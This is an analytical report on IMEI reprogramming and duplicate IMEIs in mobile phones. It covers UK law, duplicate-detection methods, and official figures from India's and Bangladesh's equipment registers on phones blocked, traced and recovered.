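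The UK's *Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002* prohibits changing a phone's unique identifier or interfering with the identifier's operation, for example by adding a chip. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The Act also covers people who possess or supply equipment for this purpose, but only if they intend it to be used unlawfully or know or believe that the recipient does, because repairers may need the same equipment for legitimate work. According to the UK Parliament's text, the possession and supply offences took effect on 4 October 2002. A later amendment made it an offence to offer to change an identifier, so prosecutors no longer need to prove that anyone altered a phone.

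Manufacturers are exempt, and so is anyone with the manufacturer's written consent. The law thus kept the repair exception and let manufacturers decide who could use it.

The first results were modest. In July 2003 a Home Office minister told Parliament that the department and police knew of three prosecutions, all ending in conviction (Hansard, 2003). The courts imposed fines, conditional discharges and a community punishment order, but no prison terms. Britain also set up a national police unit that year to combat phone theft and reprogramming. It cost about £2 million a year on average and was gradually disbanded in the mid-2010s.

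Reprogramming continued after the law took effect in 2002. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) cites a 2008 estimate that at least 5% and perhaps 8% of phones in use in the UK were reprogrammed. Without a comparable figure from before the law, we cannot tell whether it reduced the practice.

The law also did not apply abroad. GSMA's 2025 history names only Lithuania and Latvia as other European countries with similar laws. Ghana adopted almost the same offence and the same exception for manufacturers in its *Electronic Communications Act, 2008*, published by ICT Policy Africa. In 2016, according to GSMA's design principles, websites and shops in countries without such laws were openly advertising IMEI changes.

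### Protection in hardware

IMEIs became harder to alter on newer phones. GSMA traces the change to industry recommendations drawn up between 2006 and 2010, which it calls a "leap in hardware security". They led to the trusted execution environment, an area of the processor isolated from the phone's ordinary software. If the code and data that protect the IMEI are in that area, an attacker who controls the main operating system still can't easily reach them. iPhones and Android phones began to adopt stronger hardware and software protection around 2012.

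Farrell noted in 2015 that some phones stored the IMEI on a chip that could not be reprogrammed, so an attacker had to replace the chip, but that many smartphones, including some iPhones, were still reprogrammable. In 2020 the ITU found that protection varied by manufacturer.

Even a well-protected phone does not prove its identity to the network. The ITU's report describes a way to add such proof, in which the factory would give each phone a secret key and a certificate linking the key to its IMEI. When the phone connected, the network would test it much as it already tests the SIM, by sending a random number for it to sign and checking the signature against the certificate. A phone with a copied IMEI would fail this test because it lacked the right key.

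The proposal had not been implemented when the ITU published it. The industry would have had to require every phone to pass the check before gaining access to a network. Manufacturers would also have had to keep the device keys secret, and the theft of their software-signing keys suggests that they might not be able to.

### Does reprogramming still defeat blocking?

Farrell wrote in 2015 that "reprogramming trumps blacklisting," which is still true of phones whose IMEI can be changed. He saw reprogramming as thieves' natural response to blocking.

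Farrell thought a fairly simple remedy was for operators to find and block duplicate IMEIs, as Vodafone Ireland had done. He assumed that a reprogrammed phone would copy the IMEI of a legitimate one. But blocking that IMEI would also cut off the legitimate phone, and the ITU warns that this could bring complaints and lawsuits from genuine owners. The remedy also misses phones reprogrammed with an IMEI that no other phone is using.

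By 2003, British officials had identified a second weakness, in slides published by the European Commission. A phone blocked in the UK would work again abroad, and the reprogramming law did not address this. Thieves may therefore no longer need to reprogram phones, since they can export them without defeating their protection.

Recent British evidence is mostly about export. In October 2025, London's Metropolitan Police alleged that one network had smuggled up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China within a year (Tahir 2025, *Phone giants under pressure to 'design out' thefts*). For comparison, thieves took about 80,000 phones in London in 2024. GSMA's 2025 history describes a smaller-scale version, in which people in two countries that don't share a blocklist swap blocked phones. Both phones can then work again with their original IMEIs.

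The proposed remedies also suggest that many exported phones keep their original IMEIs. Mobile UK, the trade association of British network operators, called blocking IMEIs in other countries a "necessary step" against organised crime, according to BBC News' *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. Neither this nor the cloud block that the police want from Apple and Google would achieve much if exporters routinely changed IMEIs. The evidence is indirect, though, and exporters might start changing IMEIs if foreign networks began to block them.

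IMEIs are still being reprogrammed. The ITU (2026) reports increasing cases of IMEI replication around the world in the summary of a new recommendation on blocking, but it gives no figures there and discusses replication together with theft and counterfeits. A US industry working group was still seeking a federal ban on distributing equipment that disguises an IMEI when GSMA published its history in 2025.

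Farrell's claim therefore seems too broad for the expensive recent phones that dominate the British debate. Their hardware is harder to alter, and thieves can avoid the blocklist by exporting the phones with their IMEIs unchanged. The claim probably fits older and cheaper phones better, and phones from manufacturers that neglected IMEI security. The 2025 and 2026 evidence doesn't include tests of current models, so it can't show which of them an attacker could still reprogram.

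Individual cases cannot show how common IMEI reprogramming is. A conviction or a raid on a repair shop proves that someone altered phones, but the number of such cases depends heavily on how hard the police look. The three convictions in Britain by mid-2003 could reflect very little reprogramming or a great deal. Network records cover far more phones and can show how many share an IMEI, but they miss a stolen phone whose new IMEI is valid and not in use elsewhere.

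## How many phones share an IMEI

Published estimates of duplicate IMEIs range from almost none to tens of millions of connections, mainly because researchers and governments counted different things. Researchers in Britain examined individual phones, India's government counted IMEIs that each appeared on more than 100 phones, and Bangladesh's government counted connections recorded over ten years. Most of the figures lack a denominator, and they also depend on the test used to find duplicates.

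### How operators and regulators find duplicates

When a phone connects, the operator can record its IMEI together with the SIM identity, the time and the location. Detecting a cloned IMEI requires comparing many of these records. ITU's *Addressing mobile devices with a duplicate unique identifier* (2020) lists several such comparisons. ITU leaves the criteria to national regulators, so two countries with the same number of clones could publish very different totals.

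| Test | What raises suspicion | Innocent explanation | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM count | One IMEI appears with many SIM identities | A shop tries out SIM cards in one phone | An IMEI on only two or three phones |
| Time and distance | One IMEI appears in two distant places within minutes | A clock error put the wrong time on some records | Clones in the same town |
| Model match | The phone's behaviour does not fit the model its TAC denotes | The TAC describes a cellular module inside a laptop or car | A clone of the same model |
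| Allocation | GSMA never issued the TAC | The operator's copy of GSMA's list is out of date | A copied genuine IMEI |

The SIM count needs a threshold. ITU lists both a simple threshold and one based on the average number of subscriptions. A low threshold catches small-scale cloning but also flags ordinary phones, especially over a long period. If three successive owners of a second-hand phone each try four prepaid SIMs, its IMEI will appear with 12 SIM identities although nobody has copied it. A high threshold avoids this but misses small-scale cloning. India's parliamentary figures, for example, covered only IMEIs found on more than 100 phones, so they would omit an IMEI shared by 60 phones.

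The time-and-distance test gives stronger evidence of a shared IMEI. If an IMEI appears in Delhi at 10:00 and in Chennai, about 1,750 km away, at 10:20, a single phone would have had to travel at more than 5,000 km/h. Either two phones have the same IMEI or one of the records is wrong.

The model and allocation tests look for invalid IMEIs, whether or not another phone has the same one. If a handset can use only 2G but its TAC belongs to a 5G smartphone, its IMEI was probably not assigned to it. Neither test catches an IMEI that combines a genuine TAC for the right model with an invented serial number. Only the manufacturer's records can expose that. An ITU circular describes national registries that hold those records or query the manufacturer in real time. A legitimate phone bought abroad may be missing from such a registry, and would then look like a forgery.

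### Why the records do not show which phone is genuine

If two phones have the same IMEI, the operator sees that IMEI with two SIMs. It can authenticate both SIMs, but it can't verify whether the IMEI belongs to either phone. The ITU therefore treats finding duplicates and identifying the authentic device as separate problems.

When two phones share an IMEI, the one a network sees first may be the clone, because a genuine phone can sit in a shop for months while someone uses the clone. One network's records also don't show where either phone was before it joined. The number of SIMs used in each phone doesn't identify the genuine phone either, because its owner may change SIMs more often than the clone's owner.

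Identifying the genuine phone therefore takes evidence from outside the network, such as the label inside the phone, the box, the receipt or the factory's records. This evidence can also mislead, since a counterfeit may come with a matching box and a genuine shop receipt. India's register relies on people for this step. Karmakar lists the authentication of duplicate devices by "competent authorities" or manufacturers among the register's features. Such checks are practical for two phones but not for thousands. If the shared number is a row of zeros, none of the phones is the genuine one.

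### The British estimates

Britain's mobile operators were among the first to estimate how many IMEIs were duplicated, and they had a reason to give a high figure. In February 2002 the government wanted all networks to block stolen phones through a shared register. *The Prevention of Mobile Phone Theft* (Mailley, 2011) recounts that Vodafone and BT Cellnet had refused to join. BT Cellnet argued that up to 10% of IMEIs were duplicated and that blocking would cut off innocent customers. Most manufacturers disagreed. Nokia said duplication was rare and usually involved phones shipped to different parts of the world, while Sony Ericsson said it never issued the same number twice.

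By 2005 the industry had a very different estimate. Mailley read a confidential report that found very few duplicates on the shared British register. Most were on devices for tracking goods and were easy to recognise. The report concluded that operators saw no value in analysing duplicates further. In the same year, though, the head of the industry's crime forum told Mailley's research team that duplicates were still in use and that operators had to decide case by case whether to block a phone.

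The two estimates are not directly comparable, because BT Cellnet was talking about IMEIs in general, whereas the 2005 report covered the shared register. Both also suited the operators at the time, since the first supported their case against blocking and the second supported their case against spending more to find duplicates. Mailley suspected that the industry was using duplicates as an excuse.

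The estimate Farrell cited, that 5 to 8% of British phones were reprogrammed, came from *Mobile Phone Reprogramming* (Kaplankiran, Mailley and Whitehead, 2008), which examined two samples of handsets. One came from stopping phone owners in the street and the other from lost-property offices, which according to Mailley belonged to the police and the university in Loughborough, England. The researchers dialled `*#06#` to display the IMEI stored in each phone and compared it with the one printed on the label, usually under the battery. If the two differed, the phone no longer had its original number. They also treated a missing or defaced label as suspicious, because people have few reasons to remove one other than to hide a changed IMEI.

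In their summary, Kaplankiran and colleagues give a conservative estimate that 5% of the phones in their sample were "stolen or reprogrammed". Farrell mentions only reprogramming and applies the estimate to the whole country. But a phone without a label may have been stolen and still have its original IMEI. A mismatch between the label and the stored IMEI can also have an innocent cause, such as a repair that replaced the part storing the number but not the label. The researchers wanted larger and more representative samples. They wrote that if their sample was representative, millions of stolen or reprogrammed phones were in circulation, but people who lose phones in one university town may well not be representative.

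The British study also did not measure duplicates. A reprogrammed phone may have an IMEI that no other phone uses. Conversely, if a factory gives a thousand phones the same IMEI and prints it on their labels, all of them will pass the researchers' inspection. Only network records would reveal that kind of duplication.

### India's counts

In October 2009, India banned imports of handsets with no IMEI or an IMEI of all zeros. The telecoms department then ordered operators to begin rejecting calls on 30 November from these phones and any others whose IMEI was not in GSMA's database.

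Three years later, members of parliament asked how often several phones had the same IMEI. The minister's answer, in Lok Sabha's *Cloning of Mobile Number IMEI* (2012), gave the number of reported cases in which more than 100 phones had the same one. There were none in 2009, 145 in 2010, 604 in 2011 and 569 in 2012, when the year still had 12 days to run. (The Lok Sabha is the lower house of India's parliament.)

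These are counts of IMEIs. Each of the 604 IMEIs counted in 2011 was on at least 101 phones, so at least 61,004 phones were involved, and the true total could be many times higher. The minister did not say how many IMEIs operators had checked, how they found the duplicates or whether the same IMEI could be counted in more than one year.

Despite these figures, India probably had widespread duplicates in 2009 that operators began to find or report only afterwards. The 2009 order may also have made copying more attractive. A counterfeiter who had been selling phones with no valid IMEI could comply by putting one genuine number into all of them, and the phones would pass a check against GSMA's list. The minister acknowledged that no known technical solution could remove every duplicate from the network, and said a committee was studying the problem.

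In the best-known Indian case, an operator's records showed the same IMEI on 13,557 phones in several states. A police officer in Meerut, Uttar Pradesh, had paid for a repair to his Vivo phone in September 2019 (Soni, *Over 13,000 Vivo phones found to be using same IMEI number*). The phone still didn't work properly, and he found that its IMEI had changed. The police cybercrime unit confirmed that the number no longer matched the one on the box (Priezkalns, *Indian Police Find Same IMEI Used by 13,557 Handsets from Chinese Manufacturer*), and the police then asked the operator to search its records.

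In June 2020 the police opened a fraud case against the manufacturer and its service centre. A police superintendent said the company appeared at first sight to have been negligent, according to Udayavani's *Over 13,000 mobile phones found running on same IMEI, manufacturer booked* (2020). The police had also called in experts. The press coverage from that time ends before any court had decided who was responsible.

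The operator's records cannot establish that all 13,557 phones were Vivos, as reports described them. An operator works out a phone's model from the TAC, so any phone with a copied Vivo IMEI looks like a Vivo. The officer's case suggests that repair was one source of the shared IMEI, because his phone apparently left the factory with the number on its box and acquired the shared one later. If service centres had been writing one default number into replacement parts, phones in many states could have ended up with it. But a counterfeiter who copied a Vivo number could have produced much the same records.

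Other Indian figures are even rougher. Soni mentions a 2012 case in which 18,000 phones shared one IMEI, which shows how far the true totals could exceed the minimum implied by the parliamentary answer. According to Priezkalns, police in Jabalpur once claimed that 100,000 devices across the country had duplicate IMEIs.

Patna Press' *Cyber Fraud in Bihar* (June 2025), a local news report, put the number of phones with fake or duplicate IMEIs at more than 550,000 in the state of Bihar and nearly 10 million across India. It linked the Bihar figure to an investigation of complaints made through a government app, but gave no source or method for the national figure, which is not an official count. India had 1,175 million mobile connections in August 2022, so 10 million phones would be equivalent to a little under 1% of connections. This is only a rough guide, because the dates differ and some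 phones have two connections.

### What Bangladesh's register found

Bangladesh published far more detailed figures after it switched on its National Equipment Identity Register (NEIR) on 1 January 2026. The telecoms regulator intended the register to keep smuggled, counterfeit and stolen phones off the networks. On 3 January, the telecoms ministry released a list of the most widely duplicated numbers. Dhaka Tribune's *NEIR uncovers massive use of clone, fake IMEI phones across networks* (2026) reproduced 24 of them, each with more than 100,000 active connections. Some are plainly not real IMEIs.

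| Number in the IMEI field | Devices, according to the ministry | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 440015202000 | 1,949,088 | Only 12 digits |
| 35227301738634 | 1,758,848 | Same form as a genuine IMEI without its check digit |
| 35275101952326 | 1,523,571 | Same form as a genuine IMEI without its check digit |
| 0 | 586,331 | A single digit |
| 86740002031661 | 463,017 | Consecutive with the next number |
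| 86740002031662 | 413,814 | Consecutive with the previous number |
| 13579024681122 | 276,907 | Odd digits in order, then even ones |
| 15151515151515 | 210,037 | A repeating pattern |

The totals for all 24 numbers add up to about 10.3 million, but there are probably fewer phones than that. The two consecutive numbers have similar totals, as one would expect if a counterfeiter had copied both IMEIs of a dual-SIM phone into several hundred thousand others. In that case, the sum counts most of those phones twice.

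The ministry's largest figure needs even more caution. The ministry linked a single number, 99999999999999, to 39,122,534 connections over ten years. *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reported these as about 39.1 million phones, but according to Dhaka Tribune they were different combinations of an identity document, a phone number and an IMEI. Someone who had used four phone numbers in one handset over the decade would count as four combinations. The row of nines could also be a placeholder that some equipment recorded when it had no IMEI.

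Many of the devices may not have been phones. Security cameras and other connected equipment can also have identical IMEIs, and Bangladesh's operators could not tell them from phones in their data. The government has since begun tagging legally imported equipment of this kind separately.

The word "active" was also doubtful in the register's first days. Operators had uploaded more than three billion records, including old ones, and the register gave them all the date of the transfer. As a result, many people who looked up their national identity number found 30 or 40 phones in their name, according to Prothom Alo's *NEIR*. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the official in charge of the ministry, explained the error on 2 January and said correcting it would take time. The ministry published its list of duplicates the next day. If the list's totals came from the same data, they could include phones that people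 had thrown away years earlier.

Even with these reservations, phone theft doesn't easily explain duplication on this scale. Bangladesh recorded about 180,000 phone thefts in 2023, and one IMEI in the table is shared by nearly ten times that many devices. Mass-produced counterfeits and equipment that never had a proper IMEI are a likelier explanation. The ministry linked the phones to crime, citing a central bank report that 73% of digital fraud involved unregistered devices. But an unregistered phone can have its own valid IMEI, so this figure doesn't show how much fraud involves duplicates.

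The government marked the numbers of the phones it had found "grey" instead of disconnecting them, to avoid disrupting people's lives. Taiyeb promised that illegal and cloned handsets would keep working for 90 days. Traders in unofficial phones still objected, and some attacked the regulator's office on the day the register started. A court sent 45 of them to jail.

The register then stalled after the February election brought in a new government. In late October the regulator said it was waiting for the government's approval, and unofficial phones still worked freely, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s phone registry remains stalled as millions of cloned-identity devices stay connected* (2026). Earlier attempts in 2014 and 2021 had also failed. The Bangladesh Today's *NEIR rollout targets Tk 2,000cr tax evasion from illegal handsets* (2026) reports that the regulator now plans to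 restart the register in two phases, the first on 1 January 2027. That was still the target on 4 December, according to Ahmed (2026), writing in Bengali for the news site Shohoj Vashay.

### What happens when an operator blocks a shared number

When someone reports a phone stolen and other phones share its IMEI, the operator has to decide what to do. If 50 other phones share the number, blocking it cuts off service to all 51. The other 50 owners had nothing to do with the theft, although some may have knowingly bought a cheap counterfeit.

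India's central register, the CEIR, avoids this with an exception. The victim files a police complaint and then requests a block through the CEIR website. According to CEIR's user manual, the register blocks the IMEI on every network but puts "all the existing mobile numbers" that use it on an override list. The manual's stated reason is that a large number of cloned devices are active on the network, so they may stay for now.

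The override pairs the IMEI with particular subscribers, so the register refuses the IMEI unless it is used with one of the listed SIMs. In the example, the 50 other subscribers keep their service, but the network refuses the stolen phone because the thief's SIM is not on the list. GSMA's simpler advice is to leave known duplicates unblocked.

| Who tries to connect | IMEI blocked for everyone | IMEI blocked, with India's override | IMEI not blocked, as GSMA advises |
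|---|---|---|---|
| The stolen phone with a SIM new to this IMEI | Refused | Refused | Connects |
| The 50 other phones with their present SIMs | Refused | Connect | Connect |
| One of the 50 after its owner changes number | Refused | Refused | Connects |
| The stolen phone with a SIM from one of the 50 | Refused | Connects | Connects |
| Another phone given the same IMEI after the block | Refused | Refused | Connects |

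The override protects the 50 owners only as long as they keep their numbers. If an owner switches to a new number or sells the phone, the phone will stop working because of a theft the owner knows nothing about. Someone who buys the stolen phone can get round the block if he already owns one of the 50 clones, by moving his SIM from the clone to the stolen phone.

The override could also protect the thief. The victim must obtain a replacement SIM and a police report before asking for the block, which gives the thief time to use the phone with his own SIM. The manual does not exclude numbers that first appeared with the IMEI after the theft, so the register might count the thief's number as an existing one.

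Duplicates also make the stolen phone harder to trace. When someone uses a blocked phone with any SIM, the CEIR records the user's details and passes them to the police. If 51 phones have the same IMEI, those details may belong to one of the other 50 owners who has just bought a new SIM. The police can't tell the phones apart by IMEI alone, so they may visit the wrong person.

Vodafone Ireland did the opposite and blocked duplicate IMEIs, the policy that Farrell recommended. This went further than the system described in The Irish Times' *Vodafone moves to block calls by phone thieves*, which blocked a handset once it was reported stolen. Farrell, who relied on a 2006 review by Mailley and colleagues, doesn't say how many duplicates Vodafone found or what it did for customers whose phones were the originals.

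Farrell favoured the Irish policy partly because people would be less willing to buy cheap phones of doubtful origin if such phones regularly stopped working. He also expected phones with a legitimate reason for a duplicate number to be easy to identify. The British tracking devices fit this expectation, but the Meerut phones don't, since thousands of people may have had a duplicate because of a factory or repair centre they had trusted.

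The two policies suit different levels of duplication. When only two phones have the same number, blocking it harms at most one innocent owner, and the operator may be able to examine both handsets. In Bangladesh, a single number was linked to more devices than Vodafone Ireland had subscribers (1.7 million) when The Irish Times described its plans. Blocking it would cut off a vast number of people at once, which helps explain why Bangladesh chose grey tags and India an override.

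Sparing existing clones makes the block a weaker deterrent to buying them. GSMA's advice helps thieves even more, because a thief can change a stolen phone's IMEI to one that is already common, which operators know they should not block. GSMA also lets operators leave an entry from the shared list unblocked if they suspect duplication, but it asks them to check only their own networks for duplicates. An operator could therefore block an IMEI that looks unique among its own customers and, through the shared list, cut off someone else's phone with the same IMEI on another network.

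India's approach could gradually reduce the number of clones if the register refuses new ones as old phones wear out. Karmakar's October 2023 presentation describes the CEIR as detecting "fresh" clones and permitting existing phones. The manual, which cites figures from August 2022, describes this tolerance as the position "at present". Neither source gives an end date for the override or the number of subscribers on the list. Unless India has changed its practice since 2023, a blocked IMEI there can still be in use on any number of phones.

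## India's central register: what the official figures show

India's Central Equipment Identity Register (CEIR) gives every mobile operator in the country the same list of phones to refuse. It also alerts the police when someone puts a SIM into one of those phones, so that they can try to recover it. The official figures therefore include phones returned to their owners as well as phones blocked.

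The pilot version could block phones but not yet trace them, according to a Udayavani report from before the national launch, which linked the difficulty of tracking lost phones to counterfeits with the same IMEIs. The national service opened in May 2023 as part of Sanchar Saathi ("communication companion"), a government portal where people can also report suspicious calls and check which mobile connections are in their name. An app with the same services followed in January 2025. In November 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in his monthly radio programme that the service had returned more than 1.4 million phones and that people had downloaded the app nearly 30 million times, according to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helped recover over 14 lakh lost phones* (2026).

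### From the police report to the alert

The Ministry of Communications' *Sanchar Saathi CEIR Dashboard* sets out the procedure for blocking a phone. The owner files a police report and gets a replacement SIM with the old number, to which the CEIR sends a one-time password. The owner then submits a form with the police report and proof of identity. Within 24 hours of a successful request, the phone stops working on every Indian network.

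Replacing the SIM delays the block because, under Indian rules, a reissued SIM can't receive text messages for the first 24 hours. If a thief takes a phone at noon on Monday and the owner has a police report and a working SIM by three o'clock, the password can't arrive before three on Tuesday, and the block may not take effect until three on Wednesday, 51 hours after the theft. GSMA's target is one hour, with no police report, but India's extra steps make it harder to get someone else's phone blocked. The state police can also submit the request, which may avoid the wait for the password.

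When someone tries a new SIM in the blocked phone, the network matches the phone's IMEI to the blocklist and refuses service. By then, the operator knows which SIM is in the phone and roughly where the phone is. Indian operators must verify their customers' identities, so the SIM should lead to a name and address.

Blocking and tracing can operate together because a single failed attempt to connect is enough for both. IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helps recover over 77,000 stolen handsets in July* (2026) reports that the attempt triggers an alert to the owner and to the police station handling the case. The owner receives the station's name by text message and email, and the police receive the SIM details and "alternate mobile numbers". The alternate numbers probably help because the police can't ring someone on a blocked phone.

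Blocking stolen phones still conflicts with tracing them to some extent. A person who puts a SIM in a blocked phone and gets no service will probably take it out, and the phone then leaves no further trace until somebody else tries it. The police could track an unblocked phone each time it connected, but the thief could sell it as a working phone.

Tracing also depends on accurate SIM records. By December 2025, operators had disconnected more than 14.3 million connections that people had marked as "Not My Number", according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sanchar Saathi App* (2025). Some of these people may have forgotten an old SIM, but the total suggests that SIMs are often registered in someone else's name. Even an accurate record may lead to someone who bought the phone in good faith.

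Modi told listeners that nobody could use a phone after it had been blocked, even with a new SIM. That is true only on Indian mobile networks, and only if the phone still has its original IMEI and its user is not on the override list for existing clones.

An owner who gets the phone back must tell the police before asking the CEIR to unblock it. If the state police requested the block, they must also request its removal. The service advises owners by text message to reset a recovered phone to its factory settings in case someone has installed malware on it.

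### What counts as a recovery rate

The government regularly publishes three running totals. The December 2025 totals below come from the Press Information Bureau, and the October 2026 totals come from a ministry statement reported in IANS's *Sanchar Saathi crosses 30 crore visits* (2026). The percentages are calculated from these totals.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
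| Phones blocked | 3.549 million | 4.2 million | 6.096 million |
| Phones traced | 2.157 million | 2.6 million | 3.785 million |
| Phones recovered | 0.519 million | 0.723 million | over 1.4 million |
| Traced, as a share of blocked | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Recovered, as a share of blocked | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| Recovered, as a share of traced | 24% | 28% | 37% |

By December 2025, 4.2 million phones had been blocked, 2.6 million traced and 723,000 recovered. The recovery rate was therefore 17% of blocked phones, or 28% of traced phones. Officials have used traced phones as the denominator, which gives the higher rate. In mid-2025 they reported a recovery rate of 22.9%, when 3.35 million phones had been blocked, 2.02 million traced and 0.46 million returned. That rate fits only if they divided by traced phones. Dividing by blocked phones would have given about 14%.

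Dividing recoveries by traced phones is a reasonable way to judge the police, who can't follow up a phone that never reconnects. But an owner who has just lost a phone needs to know what share of all missing phones come back, and for that even the number blocked may be too small a denominator. Rediff's *Blocked, Traced, Recovered* (2025) gives earlier totals. People had reported more than 5 million phones, the register had blocked 3.1 million and traced 1.9 million, and owners had got back 422,000. That is 22% of traced phones, 14% of blocked phones and about 8% of reported phones. Rediff doesn't explain why so many reported phones were never blocked. Some owners may have found their phones first, and other requests may have failed for lack of a valid IMEI or the right documents.

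Rediff's dates for these totals, 2023 and 2024, can't be right. Owners got back 65,581 phones in the first year and about 230,000 in 2024, roughly 296,000 in all, according to the telecoms department's annual counts. The department's monthly figures for 2025 suggest that the total passed 422,000 in May.

The dashboard doesn't define "traced". Judging by how the alerts work, it means that a network detected the IMEI with a SIM after the owner reported the phone missing. The police may still not know who has the phone.

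On that reading, the 62% is the most informative figure in the table. Most of the blocked phones apparently reappeared on an Indian network with their original IMEIs, so nobody had reprogrammed them, broken them up for parts or taken them abroad before then. Some may have gone abroad or to a repair shop later, once the buyer found they didn't work. Clones also inflate the figure, because a SIM in another phone with the same IMEI could look like a trace of the missing one. London police data also supports this reading, with 78% of stolen phones later connecting again, although that figure is not limited to British networks or to phones still in Britain.

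The share of phones traced has hardly changed since July 2025. An undated version of the dashboard also gives 62%, with 3,599,757 phones traced out of 5,784,779 blocked. But the police have clearly become much faster at returning phones. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the totals rose by about 1.9 million phones blocked, 1.2 million traced and at least 0.68 million recovered. That is 57 recoveries for every 100 new traces, compared with 28 for every 100 up to December. Some of the phones recovered in 2026 were old cases, so 57% isn't the recovery rate for newly traced phones.

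The number of phones returned to owners each month also rose, from 25,799 in April 2025 to 77,692 in July 2026, the first month above 75,000. The ministry credited closer work between its staff, the operators and the police, and changes such as giving the police the additional phone numbers. This explanation is plausible because the share of phones traced stayed level, but the ministry did not publish any test of which change had helped.

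At the end of November, Modi put the number of phones returned to their owners at more than 1.4 million, no higher than the ministry's figure in early October. If recoveries had continued at the pace of the preceding months, owners would have got back over 100,000 more phones by then, so he was probably using the October figure.

### The same register in different states

National totals hide very large differences between states. The next table uses Rediff's state figures, which probably run to the spring of 2025 like its national ones. Several of the traced totals are rounded.

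| State or territory | Traced | Recovered | Recovered, as a share of traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telangana | 180,000 | 78,842 | 44% |
| Rajasthan | 65,368 | 26,498 | 41% |
| Karnataka | 200,000 | 78,507 | 39% |
| Gujarat | 56,589 | 21,211 | 37% |
| Andhra Pradesh | 67,454 | 24,198 | 36% |
| Tamil Nadu | 77,564 | 25,852 | 33% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 110,000 | 27,537 | 25% |
| Delhi | 460,000 | 8,951 | 2% |

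All these police forces use the same register and largely the same operators, so the technology can't account for a gap between 2% and 44%. Delhi had nearly a quarter of the country's traced phones but only about 2% of the country's recoveries. Without Delhi, the national rate would have been 29% instead of 22%. Its police may have given phones a low priority or had too many cases to follow up. Geography may also matter, because a phone stolen in the capital can easily turn up in another state, where Delhi's officers would need to travel or ask another force for help.

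Delhi's results have since improved but remain modest. Rakesh Kumar Singh (2026) reports police figures for ten and a half months of 2026 in the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran. People filed more than 500,000 online police reports about missing phones. The police found 73,772 of the phones (about 15% of those reported) and returned 31,024 to their owners (about 6%).

The police had found the other 42,700 or so phones but could not match them to their owners. Some people had given a wrong contact number or had since changed their SIM, and other reports contained a wrong IMEI. A phone's IMEI does not identify its owner, so the police depend on the details in the report. Testing the check digit when the owner fills in the form would catch most typing errors in the IMEI, but not an out-of-date phone number.

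Delhi's figures also make the national count of "recovered" phones harder to interpret. The Press Information Bureau's figure is for phones returned to their owners, whereas the ministry's October statement, as IANS reported it, refers to phones recovered. In Delhi, more than twice as many phones were found as were returned. If any state counts phones in police storerooms as recovered, the national total will overstate how many owners got their phones back.

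### What the totals leave out

The totals include only phones that their owners managed to report. Singh notes that many people in Delhi can't file an online report because they don't know their phone's IMEI. Others presumably don't think a cheap phone is worth a visit to the police and a new SIM. The register therefore doesn't directly count thefts. A rise in blocked phones could mean that thieves took more phones, or just that more people had heard of the service. The app and the publicity around it make the second explanation quite likely for 2025 and 2026.

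The totals also combine lost phones with stolen ones. Police can recover a phone much more easily from someone who found it in a taxi and tried it with his own SIM than from a dealer in stolen goods. The finder may hand it over after one call. If lost phones make up a large part of the 1.4 million recoveries, the register may be returning lost property very well while doing little about theft. Separate totals would show how many of the recovered phones had been stolen, and the police reports should contain the information needed to produce them.

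Blocked phones appear only in the blocked total if they leave India without reconnecting there, are broken up for parts, are given a new IMEI or lie unused. In October 2026, 2.3 million blocked phones were untraced, and the totals don't show how many fall into each of these groups.

The Press Information Bureau's list of results includes 620,000 "fraud-linked" IMEIs that the government had blocked, in addition to the lost and stolen phones. Elsewhere, the same document gives a figure of 319,000 devices blocked in the campaign against telecoms fraud. The figures may differ because they use different dates or definitions or, more simply, because most of the phones had two SIM slots and therefore two IMEIs.

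Above all, the figures don't show how many phones the police would have recovered without the register. Police could already trace a phone by asking an operator to search its records for the IMEI, as officers in Meerut did. The CEIR automated this search and extended it to all the operators at once, which must have saved a lot of work. But some of the 1.4 million owners would have got their phones back anyway. A count of phones recovered in the same districts before the service started would give a rough baseline, but the official totals start with the national launch.

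### Registering phones before they are sold

India also tries to keep phones with bad IMEIs off the market. A second system, the Indian Counterfeited Device Restriction (ICDR) portal, has issued IMEI certificates for imports since 28 January 2020. The Department of Telecommunications (2021) said in a public notice that importers needed these certificates to bring phones through customs, and that registration was free at the time. The portal checks the IMEIs against GSMA's data before it issues a certificate.

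In September 2022 the government extended the duty to phones made in India. The Department of Telecommunications' *Prevention of Tampering of the Mobile Device Equipment Identification Number (Amendment) Rules* (2022) requires manufacturers to register every phone's IMEI before its first sale. Importers must do so before a phone enters the country, even one meant only for testing or research. These duties now fall under newer telecoms security rules, and the department's *Use of ICDR portal under the Telecom Cyber Security Rules* (2026), a circular dated 12 August, confirmed that companies should keep using the same portal.

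GSMA's data cover only model codes, so the portal's check can't show that a particular phone is genuine. But if every company registers all its phones, the government will have a list of individual IMEIs, which GSMA lacks. The government can then spot an IMEI that has a genuine model code but that no manufacturer ever put into a phone. The list would still miss phones sold before the rules began and phones that visitors bring in, so an IMEI's absence from it doesn't prove that the phone is fake.

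Under an amendment of 22 October 2025, the government can direct manufacturers not to give a new phone an IMEI that is already active on an Indian network. Conventus Law identifies this as rule 8(4A) and describes the changes as safeguards against tampered phones in the second-hand trade. Because serial numbers run in order, a counterfeiter can guess numbers that a company has not reached yet, and the company's next batch of genuine phones would then be duplicates on the day they went on sale. Under the rule, the company skips those numbers, which protects people who buy the new phones. But the counterfeiter's phones are then left with IMEIs that no genuine phone will ever have, so duplicate checks will not catch them and only the registration records could.

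The same amendment covers used phones. According to SCC Online, the government may keep a database of tampered and restricted IMEIs, and anyone who buys or sells a used device must first pay a fee to check that the phone isn't in it. The wording is broad enough to include someone selling an old phone to a neighbour. The Department of Telecommunications says it republished the amendment by mistake a week later and then rescinded the second notification, which left the original in force.

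Buyers could already look up a phone without this database. They can text its IMEI to 14422 or enter it on the portal, and the ministry advises them to avoid any phone that comes up as blacklisted, duplicate or already in use. The "already in use" warning helps someone buying a phone sold as new, but not someone buying second-hand, because every second-hand phone has been used before. A thief can also sell a phone before its owner has managed to block it, and with a possible two-day delay, the check may well come back clean.

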